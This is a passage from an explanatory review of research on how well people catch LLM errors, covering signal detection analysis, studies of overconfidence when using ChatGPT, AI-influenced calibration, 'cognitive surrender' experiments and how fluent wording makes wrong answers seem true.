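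The same thing happens outside medicine. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists reviewed LLM answers to questions about scholarly papers, and half worried that plausible but incorrect statements would mislead non-experts. One LLM, asked to compare older and newer studies, gave generic contrasts and missed the main methodological advance. The comparison would have looked reasonable to a reader who didn't know the paper.

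### Why suspicion cannot replace knowledge

A person could catch every wrong answer by objecting to everything, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of right answers that she also flags. Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that every answer gives the reader some degree of doubt, and that wrong answers cause more doubt on average, though the two ranges overlap. The reader objects when her doubt passes a threshold, called the criterion. Her ability to tell wrong answers from right ones is the distance between the two averages, known as d′ ("d-prime"):

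$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. An expert who flags 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones therefore has a d′ of 2. A novice who flags 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones has a d′ of 0.5, and a person with a d′ of 0 can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The expert and the novice both have a neutral criterion, halfway between the two averages, so each misses wrong answers at the same rate as they flag right ones.

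The novice can change her criterion by deciding to be more suspicious or more trusting, but this doesn't change her d′. The table shows the results when these hypothetical readers each judge 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong.

| Reader | d′ | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Number of right answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, neutral | 2 | 84% | 16% | 143 | 37% |
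| Novice, neutral | 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 361 | 14% |
| Novice, suspicious | 0.5 | 84% | 69% | 622 | 12% |
| Novice, trusting | 0.5 | 13% | 5% | 45 | 22% |

The suspicious novice catches as many errors as the expert, but she flags 706 answers to do it. Only 12% of those are wrong, compared with 10% of all the answers, so an answer she flags is only slightly more likely to be wrong than one picked at random. If she rejected every answer she flagged, she would throw out 622 correct ones.

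Suspicion is useful if it leads her to consult a manual or an electrician, which can provide the knowledge she lacks. But she would have to check seven answers in ten, and for some of them she would not know where to look. Stevens News reports that participants who trusted the statistics chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly. They may have been better at telling wrong replies from correct ones, or just more willing to object, in which case they would also have reported more of its correct replies.

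A d′ of 0.5 may overstate how well novices tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.6 for non-specialists judging LLM answers, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.35 if doubts about right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width.

### What lay readers and students catch

The trusting novice in the table closely resembles the lay readers in an experiment on medical advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early LLM, answer 150 questions that people had asked doctors on a health website. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers. The researchers then assembled 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 written by doctors. Each participant read ten of these answers, without knowing who had written them, and said whether each was valid.

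The 96 participants in the analysis called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, and 87% of the inaccurate ones. This gives a d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, of about 0.5, with a strong bias toward calling answers valid. They called doctors' answers valid less often, 81% of the time. They were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI advice (3.85 on a five-point scale) as the accurate advice (4.00).

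The physicians' ratings are an imperfect standard, however. An answer could count as inaccurate if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of the answers that lay readers accepted may have been incomplete rather than wrong. The physicians also knew they were rating an AI's answers. Shekar and colleagues later had other physicians rate answers from AI and doctors without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. If that bias affected the original ratings, lay readers accepted fewer inaccurate answers than the figures suggest.

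People who know the subject can do far better. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to basic problems in mechanics and electromagnetism, two right and two wrong. All the students had taken or were taking a relevant course. They rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time and the right ones 21% of the time, for a d′ of about 2.2. The wrong solutions were typical of the model, which chose the same wrong option in most of 100 attempts at each of those two problems.

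The students had advantages over the statistics learners, who reported few errors. They could work out an answer themselves and compare it with the AI's, and Deutsch and Oca asked them directly whether each solution was correct. Someone studying with a chatbot is thinking about the subject and has to stop to consider whether the chatbot is wrong. The experiment used only four problems and students from one university, so it can't give a precise detection rate, but it shows that some people notice errors an LLM states confidently.

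Students who used AI more often were less accurate at judging the solutions, with a correlation of −0.36. Frequent use might make people less critical, or students who find physics difficult might turn to AI more. A study of 38 people can't distinguish between these explanations.

Two experiments with maths tutors measured knowledge more directly. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, 77 primary school pupils heard a robot give answers generated by ChatGPT. Most could tell right answers from wrong ones, and those who could answer the maths question themselves were better at it. *When LLMs Hallucinate* tested how learners respond to erroneous feedback from an LLM, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising the errors. Learners who received only erroneous feedback still improved, apparently because they noticed the errors and spent longer thinking about them. Errors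 that learners catch may therefore do little harm to learning, and may even help.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow and found that 52% contained incorrect information. Programmers in their user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. The 52% error rate applies to a 2023 chatbot and shouldn't be used to estimate the error rate of current ones. It is harder to say how the 39% would change with newer chatbots, because it depends on both how subtle the errors are and who is reading.

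### Errors that experts miss

Domain knowledge only partly protects people from bad advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists with different levels of experience rated 40 mammograms for signs of cancer. They saw suggested ratings from an image-reading AI, rather than text from an LLM, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while the very experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A test using only correct suggestions would therefore have shown little benefit from experience.

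An LLM's citations can have a similar effect on physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without an LLM, and using it raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted 92% of its wrong recommendations when no citation supported them, but only 35% when one did. Citations also raised their acceptance of correct recommendations from 34% to 77%, so the physicians became more willing to accept recommendations whether they were right or wrong, which signal detection theory calls a shift in criterion.

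These physicians had checked the sources, at least enough to rate whether each one supported the answer. Checking made many of them more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. However, physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to say that its source supported it, so the citations may not explain all of the effect.

Experts are harder to mislead in some settings. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Over 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The researchers put the rate of harmful changes at about 7%, but this is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so wrong advice must have misled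 the experts more often than that.

Experts in one field can be novices in another. The three evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study were researchers in communication technology, but the questions covered health policy, bus refunds and travel planning. One chatbot was asked to plan a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with dates that allowed travel only in mid-May. It suggested three blossom festivals held at other times and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by mid-May. The evaluators rarely reported such problems, though they could have caught this one by comparing the end of the answer with the beginning. They tended to reward length and the number of references.

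In the last round, the researchers asked the three evaluators to look for errors and based the questions on things that don't exist. One question asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected. A reader might reasonably take such a list as useful background, and three people are too few to give a detection rate. Still, the evaluators were experienced academics who knew the purpose of the study, and they continued to miss errors even when told to look for them.

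### What changes as models make fewer errors

Better models tend to make the remaining errors harder to catch. Obvious mistakes become rarer, and users who seldom find an error have less reason to look for one. But the number of errors that get past users can fall even while their detection rate drops, as these invented figures for 1,000 answers show:

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
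| Wrong answers | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share of wrong answers caught | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong answers caught | 120 | 4 |
| Wrong answers that slip through | 80 | 16 |

Users of the better model look worse in any experiment that measures only detection, but they believe a fifth as many errors. Even if they caught none, they would believe only 20. The advantage disappears if the better model encourages people to ask five times as many questions, since they would then believe 80 errors again. It could also disappear if people began to trust the model with decisions where a single error does more damage.

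When errors are rare, it is also reasonable for novices to stop objecting. With 20 wrong answers in 1,000, the neutral novice with a d′ of 0.5 would catch 12 errors and wrongly flag 393 correct answers. Even the expert would catch 17 and wrongly flag 155, so about nine in ten of his objections would be mistaken. A low detection rate can therefore reflect a sensible response to a reliable system as well as carelessness, though it is still a problem for anyone who receives a wrong answer.

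Error rates vary too much by task for a single figure like 2% to be realistic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of a question. So even if a chatbot correctly answers a question that a user can answer herself, she can't be sure it will get a similar one right.

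These figures probably overstate how often the best models fail on simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five leading models got wrong. Users could catch most of these errors without domain knowledge, for example by counting the mugs in the picture.

People who ask a chatbot for the voter registration deadline usually don't know it, so they may not notice a wrong answer. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported on a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how and when to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers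 was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had tested both this interface and the ordinary website and got similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

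In one reply that NPR saw, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied, a deadline is an arbitrary fact, and a wrong date looks no different from a right one. A voter who didn't already know the date would have to look it up elsewhere to find the mistake, and nothing in the reply would prompt her to.

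## How using AI changes people's estimates of their own performance

A user who misses a chatbot's mistake counts that answer among the ones she got right. If such mistakes are hard to notice, people who rely on chatbots should overestimate their performance. In the most direct test of this, by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who used ChatGPT greatly overestimated their scores. But in the second study, people who worked without AI overestimated theirs by just as much.

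### Scores and estimates with ChatGPT

In the first study, 246 people in the US answered 20 logic problems using ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o. They had to send it at least one message per problem. On average, they scored 12.98 out of 20 but guessed they had scored 16.50. People who took the same test unaided in a study by Jansen and colleagues averaged 9.45, so ChatGPT probably helped a good deal.

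ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly more than participants scored with its help. Just over half of the participants beat ChatGPT's average, but none scored above 16.

These figures come from the preprint. The journal *Computers in Human Behavior* published the study in October 2025 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. Dolan's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (2025), a news report on the published article, gives rounded figures that match the preprint's.

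Participants may have overestimated their own scores largely because they overestimated ChatGPT. After the test, they guessed that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 problems right, about four more than it did. When asked how they had used it, 145 of the 246 described relying on it heavily, for instance by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who hands in ChatGPT's answers and believes that 17 or 18 of them are right would reasonably guess about 17 for herself.

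(The 17.7 is slightly unreliable. The guesses vary more than a 20-point scale allows, so a few people must have typed numbers above 20. But two of the four groups into which the researchers sorted participants by score show no sign of this, and they averaged 17.7 and 18.0.)

Working with ChatGPT for 40 minutes barely changed how good participants thought they were at logic. Before the test, they thought they would get 11.64 problems right without AI, and afterwards they thought they would have got 11.61. Both estimates were probably about two points too high, judging by Jansen and colleagues' sample. Participants' estimate of how many problems ChatGPT would get right rose from 16.5 to 17.7, although ChatGPT gets about a third of them wrong.

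The study's press release, Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, says that most users rarely sent more than one message per problem and suggests that this gave them few clues to how well they were doing. The preprint reports 11,944 messages, an average of 2.4 per problem, so if the release is right, a minority must have sent many more.

### Whether the Dunning-Kruger effect vanished

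Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappears when people use AI. Dolan reported that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts. The preprint's averages say otherwise:

| Group by score | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
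| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

(The groups are meant to be quarters, but so many people had the same score that they came out unequal. Everyone in the second group scored exactly 14, for example.)

The lowest group overestimated by nearly three points more than the highest, a statistically significant difference. If the Dunning-Kruger effect just means that low scorers overestimate more, it shrank but did not vanish. The researchers were using a stricter definition, which comes from their statistical model. In simplified form, the model is:

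$$\text{score}=20\,\Phi(\theta)\qquad\qquad \text{estimate}=20\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta+b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is a person's skill, and $\Phi$ converts a position on the bell curve into a share of problems, so that a skill of 0 means 50% right and a skill of 1 means 84%. The bias, $b$, raises everyone's estimate. The noise, $\sigma$, represents how little people know about their own skill. When it is above 1, it pulls all estimates towards the middle of the scale rather than scattering them at random, so good and bad performers make similar guesses. When it is exactly 1, estimates match skill apart from the bias.

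Fernandes and colleagues say there is a Dunning-Kruger effect only if the bias is above 0 and the noise is above 1. For Jansen and colleagues' unaided sample, they estimated a bias of 0.23 and noise of 1.78. For their own ChatGPT users, the bias was 0.45 and the noise 1.01. Putting these values into the formulas gives the following estimates:

| Actual score | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
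|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 12.1 | 15.1 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Without AI, a person who scores 8 overestimates their score, while a person who scores 16 underestimates it. With AI, both overestimate. The low scorer still overestimates by more (3.5 points compared with 2.0), but in this model that is only because a person who scores 16 can overestimate by at most four points.

Taken at face value, the model shows that AI users consistently overestimate their performance, but that their estimates follow real differences in performance better than unaided people's estimates do.

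Part of the flattening, however, can be explained by how close together the scores were. Most participants relied heavily on the same chatbot, so more than half of them scored 14, 15 or 16. If everyone had guessed the same score, the lowest group would still have overestimated by about five points more than the highest. In the unaided sample, where scores were more spread out, the difference between the bottom and top quarters would have been about nine points. AI can therefore shrink the pattern considerably without changing what anyone knows about their own performance. Fernandes and colleagues similarly acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled yet still unaware of how they did.

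### Overestimation without AI

The first study borrowed its comparison group from earlier research. The second recruited its own, and promised everyone a 50p bonus for an accurate estimate of their score, in case people had simply not been trying. (In the end everyone got the bonus.) These are the results:

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Average score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
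| Average estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in right answers | 86% | 78% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 83% | 73% |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Using ChatGPT improved people's answers, but they judged those answers about as poorly as people working alone judged theirs. ChatGPT users scored 3.6 points higher and estimated their own scores 3.5 points higher, so both groups overestimated their performance by almost the same amount. Their metacognitive sensitivity, measured by AUC, was also nearly the same.

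Aalto University's press release and Dolan's report omit this result. They describe the overestimation among AI users and leave readers to assume that AI caused it. Landymore, in *Mind Games*, went further and wrote that AI appears to make the Dunning-Kruger effect even worse.

The two studies also disagree about bias. In the first, estimated bias was twice as high with AI as without it. In the second, it was slightly lower with AI (0.63 against 0.75), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fernandes and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the second study's smaller sample. That study is still the better evidence of AI's effect, because it compared people recruited at the same time and given the same instructions.

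It isn't a perfect comparison. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people in the unaided group and only five of the 250 in the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the unaided people who remained may have been unusually careful. (The preprint's averages for subgroups also imply an unaided score of about 9.5 instead of 9.71, which would make the unaided group's overestimation slightly larger.)

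The finding about noise held up, though less clearly. Noise was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, and the plausible ranges overlap. The raw figures are even less clear, since the correlation between people's estimates and their scores was 0.34 with ChatGPT and 0.25 without, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Low scorers overestimated their performance more in both groups.

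By one measure, ChatGPT users judged their own performance less accurately than people working alone. They made nearly seven mistakes on average but thought they had made about three, less than half the actual number. People working alone made about ten and thought they had made six. When someone is deciding whether to check her work, the number of mistakes she thinks it contains may matter more than the gap between her score and her estimate.

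### AI literacy

The finding that knowing about AI makes people more overconfident got nearly as much attention. Aalto University called it a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect and quoted Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

In both studies, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, but the correlations were small (0.21 and 0.20) and explained only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Two other kinds of AI literacy, critical appraisal and practical use, had weaker links with overestimation, and only one of those four correlations (two per study) was statistically significant. Claimed technical understanding had almost no relationship with how well people scored.

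Participants also rated their own AI literacy. Some people rate themselves highly on everything, so they would claim both to understand AI and to have done well on the test. This would produce a small correlation even if knowledge of AI had no effect on anyone's judgement. The result is still evidence against the idea that people who feel comfortable with AI will judge their work with it more accurately. It is not a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect, which concerns skill at the task itself.

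### Other tasks and newer models

Participants in both studies used one chatbot, GPT-4o, on one kind of problem, and the result depends heavily on its error rate. People guessed that they had answered about 17 out of 20 questions correctly, which was too high because GPT-4o gets fewer than 14 right. Someone who made the same guess after copying answers from a model that gets 19 right would be underestimating their score. As models improve, this overestimation could shrink or reverse without people getting any better at spotting mistakes. It could remain just as large on tasks where the newest models still fail often.

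In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a later study of a different task, 704 people predicted their scores on a final test marked out of six and, on average, did better than they had predicted. The group without AI underestimated by 0.93 points and the group with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. Differences among the five groups were not statistically significant, either in these errors or in AUC, which was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the ordinary assistant. Whether people guess too high or too low varies with the task, as Moore and Healy found for people working alone. Like Fernandes and colleagues' second study, the experiment found that AI made little difference to the size of the error.

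The design of an AI tool may affect how accurately people judge their own understanding. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, built a study tool that let students interact with an LLM in three ways. A mode based on what they call future-self explanations took the most mental effort and brought students' perceived understanding closest to their actual understanding. But students learned most from a different mode, which gave them guided hints, so a tool that helps people learn won't necessarily help them judge how much they have learned.

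People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which reports three studies with 2,691 participants, found that people expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved only 7.5. Like the guess that ChatGPT would get 17.7 problems right, this is a mistake about the AI, and it could lead people to use a chatbot for work they could do just as quickly themselves.

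### Koch's decoupling model

Koch argues that the Dunning-Kruger effect is the wrong model for how people judge their own performance with AI, because it has only two variables, how good people are and how good they think they are. The quality of an essay written without AI is evidence of the writer's ability, since a novice's essay usually reads like a novice's, but a novice using AI can hand in an essay that looks like an expert's. Koch proposes tracking four variables: output, understanding, calibration and self-assessment. In this model, AI improves output much more than understanding, people's self-assessment rises with their output, and their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

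There is good evidence that AI can improve people's output without improving their understanding. Koch cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 students practised maths, some of them with chatbots based on GPT-4. An ordinary chatbot raised its users' performance during practice by 48%, but when they later worked without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version designed to protect learning largely avoided this harm.

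In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, scores rose by 3.6 points and people's estimates of their scores rose by 3.5, which fits the claim about self-assessment almost exactly. But participants were estimating how many problems they got right *using the AI*, so accurate estimates should rise with scores. It would be worrying if people mistook the AI's ability for their own. The first study is evidence against this, because people's estimates of what they could do without AI did not change.

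However, that was a single session of logic puzzles. A homeowner who reads a clear explanation of circuit breakers may feel that she understands wiring, whereas someone who pastes 20 puzzles into a chat window doesn't feel that she understands logic. Months of producing good work with AI could also change people's opinion of themselves, even though a 40-minute session doesn't.

Calibration neither improved nor clearly got worse in the second study. Koch's model allows for both stagnation and decline, so this part of it is hard to refute. Koch also expects self-assessment to be inaccurate mainly when people base their confidence on how fluent the output is or how certain the AI sounds, and less so when they have domain knowledge or outside feedback. This prediction is easier to test because an experiment could vary these factors.

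The model is a useful reminder to measure four variables separately, and Koch is right that "AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect" describes the evidence badly. The model is less convincing as an account of what AI does to people, because no single experiment that Koch cites measures all four. Koch acknowledges this and adds that the direct evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks.

### Picking up the AI's confidence

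One mechanism in Koch's account is that an AI's confidence influences how confident its users are. The evidence comes from a study by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025). *As Confidence Aligns* asked 270 people to judge whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each, such as age, occupation and years of education. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, rating their confidence in each answer from 51% to 100%. The AI was a conventional prediction program, not an LLM. It got 80% of its questions right, and its average confidence was 80.4%. People answering alone got about 64% right.

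In the middle round, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating before they saw the AI's response to that question, so the AI could only have influenced these ratings through the confidence it had shown on earlier questions. Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's during this round and remained closer in the last round, when they no longer had the AI. This happened whether the AI gave advice, had an equal say or made the decision itself. Telling participants after every question whether they had been right weakened the effect, which was no longer statistically significant for them in the last round.

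Participants became no more accurate, so the change in their confidence made most of them worse calibrated. During the middle round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% confidence took their confidence further from their actual accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% improved their calibration. A less confident AI might have improved most people's calibration.

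The experiment had no group that answered all 120 questions without an AI, so it can't rule out the effect of practice. Practice might make people more confident, and since most of them started below the AI's 80% confidence, that alone would bring them closer to it. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started above the AI became less confident, but regression to the mean would produce some of that decrease. They accept that something other than the AI may have raised people's confidence. Showing one group an AI that is 60% confident and another an AI that is 90% confident would show whether the AI's confidence affects people's own.

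When the AI acted as an adviser, participants also rated their confidence in a final answer after seeing its advice. These ratings averaged within three points of the AI's confidence, compared with eight points for their initial answers. This seems reasonable, because the final answers matched the AI's 88% of the time and the AI was right 80% of the time, so confidence of around 80% was about right.

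### How self-assessment affects reliance

Someone choosing between her own answer and an AI's should pick whichever is more likely to be right, so she has to estimate both her own accuracy and the AI's. She will reject good advice if she overrates herself and accept bad advice if she overrates the AI.

Suppose a student gets 60% of a certain kind of question right and an AI gets 80% right. If she thinks she gets 90% right, she will keep her own answers and score 20 percentage points lower than if she had used the AI's. If she thinks the AI gets 95% right, she will follow it, which is usually the better choice. Her excessive trust lowers her score only on questions where she knew better or could have found the right answer by checking.

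The word "overconfident" covers people who make opposite mistakes. The ChatGPT users in Fernandes and colleagues' studies overrated their joint work, apparently because they trusted the AI. People who overrate their *unaided* ability tend to ignore the AI. Koch cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), *Knowing about knowing*, in which 249 people worked with an AI system. Those who overestimated their own competence relied on it too little, turning down recommendations they should have accepted.

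Li and colleagues found the same tendency among the 90 participants whose AI acted as an adviser. Participants with worse calibration more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.34) and less often abandoned a right answer when the AI was wrong (−0.23). Most of the 90 were overconfident, so poor calibration usually meant trusting themselves too much. Participants with worse calibration also gave somewhat less accurate final answers.

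Self-confidence looks more helpful in *The impact of generative AI on critical thinking* (Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Koch also describes. In it, 319 knowledge workers reported on 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more said they put less effort into critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities said they did more to evaluate and steer its output.

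The two studies are compatible because He, Kuiper and Gadiraju looked at people who overestimated themselves, while the confident workers in Lee and colleagues' survey may have been as capable as they thought. People who know their job well have more reason to question an AI's work and are more likely to question the right parts. But the survey can't show whether the workers who reported more scrutiny caught more errors, or whether some of them rejected good work.

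### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on how readily people accept wrong answers. The experiments used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could choose to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

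In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8% of the questions right. Another 238 had access to it, and they got 71.0% right on questions where it was set to be correct and 31.5% on questions where it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat for a little over half of the questions. When they did, they adopted correct answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80%. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

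The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Many people would have given the same wrong answers without it, since those who had no chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. People who opened the chat may also have been the ones who had the least idea of the answer. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, and it implies that a wrong chatbot changed about one answer in seven from right to wrong. A correct chatbot changed about one in four from wrong to right.

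People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall (77% compared with 65%). The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so they would have got about 51% of the questions right, only five points more than people without it. AI therefore made people more overconfident, unlike in Fernandes and colleagues' second study.

The likely reason is that Shaw and Nave deliberately made their chatbot give wrong answers far more often than participants had reason to expect. Participants' trust in it came from their experience with ordinary chatbots, and a 12-point rise in confidence would have been too small if this one had always been right. Getting more wrong answers did not significantly lower their confidence, which suggests that they weren't noticing the errors.

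In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer questions right, but there was no reliable evidence that the time limit made them worse at telling the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones.

In the third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents per correct answer, plus a chance to win more in a lottery, and told them after each question whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more suspicious. But they still got only 45.5% of questions right when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

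The experiment combined the money with the feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped. It does show that some of the uncritical acceptance came from a lack of effort or warning, since these participants had the same kind of puzzles and the same unreliable chatbot. But many people can solve these puzzles if they stop to think, whereas a homeowner asking about her circuit breaker might not know which amperage is safe, however much she was offered for the right answer.

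People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, both in the first experiment and in all three combined. People who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow them. The third experiment recorded participants' confidence in each answer. A rating ten points higher went with 22% higher odds of being correct, but participants were no less confident when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

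## How fluent wording, length, certainty and citations make wrong answers more believable

In Shaw and Nave's final experiment, people were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Its wrong answers presumably read as smoothly as its right ones. People can mistake the ease of reading or understanding a text, which psychologists call processing fluency, for a sign that the text is true.

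The homeowner with the tripping breaker read four short, clear steps. She didn't have to reread any of them and nothing seemed out of place, so she naturally felt that the advice made sense. But much of that feeling came from the writing, and a dangerous repair is as easy to describe clearly as a safe one.

### Why ease of reading feels like truth

True statements tend to be familiar and to fit what a person already knows, which makes them easier to understand. Ease is therefore often a reasonable sign that a statement is true. But people notice the ease without noticing its cause, so anything else that makes a statement easier to understand can also make it seem truer.

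Repetition, readable print and rhyme can all make a statement more believable. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Statements that appeared in every session seemed truer in the later ones, whether or not they were true. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people claims such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background and varied only the colour of the print. People called the claims true more often when the colour was easy to read. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that unfamiliar sayings seemed more accurate when they rhymed, so that "Woes unite foes" was more convincing than "Woes unite enemies".

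These experiments used single sentences, and most participants had little else to judge by, whereas someone reading a whole chatbot answer can also consider its reasons. The link between ease of reading and perceived truth can also change. Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements that were usually false when they were easy to read, and afterwards they judged easy statements to be less true. Chatbot users could in principle learn to distrust fluent answers in the same way, but only if they found out which of the fluent answers they had read were false.

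Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that reading a false statement twice made it seem truer, even to people who knew the right answer. One of the statements was "A sari is the name of the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots" (the right answer is a kilt).

Fluency also differs from length and sophistication. Oppenheimer (2006) found that readers thought less of writers who used needlessly long words, because these made the text harder to read. An LLM's answer can be long and still easy to read, so an experimental effect of length is not necessarily an effect of fluency.

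### Why presentation matters more to novices

An expert and a novice can be equally impressed by a polished answer and still end up believing it to very different degrees. Suppose that a reader starts with some idea of how likely the answer is to be right, then adjusts it for the answer's content and again for its presentation. These adjustments add up if she measures her belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

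$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\text{prior}+\text{evidence from content}+\text{evidence from presentation}$$

Here $p$ is the probability she assigns to the answer being right. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

In this example, an expert and a novice both start with even odds, a prior of 0, and read a wrong answer. The expert sees strong signs that it is wrong, worth −3, while the novice has only a vague doubt, worth −0.3. Polish adds 1 for each. The table also shows a right answer, for which the evidence from content has the opposite sign.

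| Reader and answer | Evidence from content | Belief in plain version | Belief in polished version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, wrong answer | −3 | 5% | 12% |
| Novice, wrong answer | −0.3 | 43% | 67% |
| Expert, right answer | +3 | 95% | 98% |
| Novice, right answer | +0.3 | 57% | 79% |

The numbers are invented, and the model is a hypothesis that experiments would have to test. Both readers in the model give polish the same weight, but it raises the novice's belief in the wrong answer by 24 points and the expert's by only 7. The novice also goes from thinking the answer is probably wrong to thinking it is probably right, so polish could change what she does.

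Polished presentation also raises the novice's belief in right answers. The difference between her log-odds for right and wrong answers stays at 0.6, so she trusts both kinds of answer more but is no worse at telling them apart.

Polish could do more damage than this if it also made people read less carefully. Suppose the expert skims a well-written answer and picks up only half the evidence against it, −1.5 instead of −3. With polish adding 1, he would give the wrong answer a 38% chance of being right. He would trust it more and also be worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

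### Length

Steyvers and colleagues used three lengths of reply in their nine-version experiment, and each increase in length made the 179 participants more confident that the LLM was right. The shortest replies gave only the answer and the LLM's confidence in it. The others added either a short explanation, with a median of 24 to 34 words depending on the LLM, or a long one, with a median of 64 to 115.

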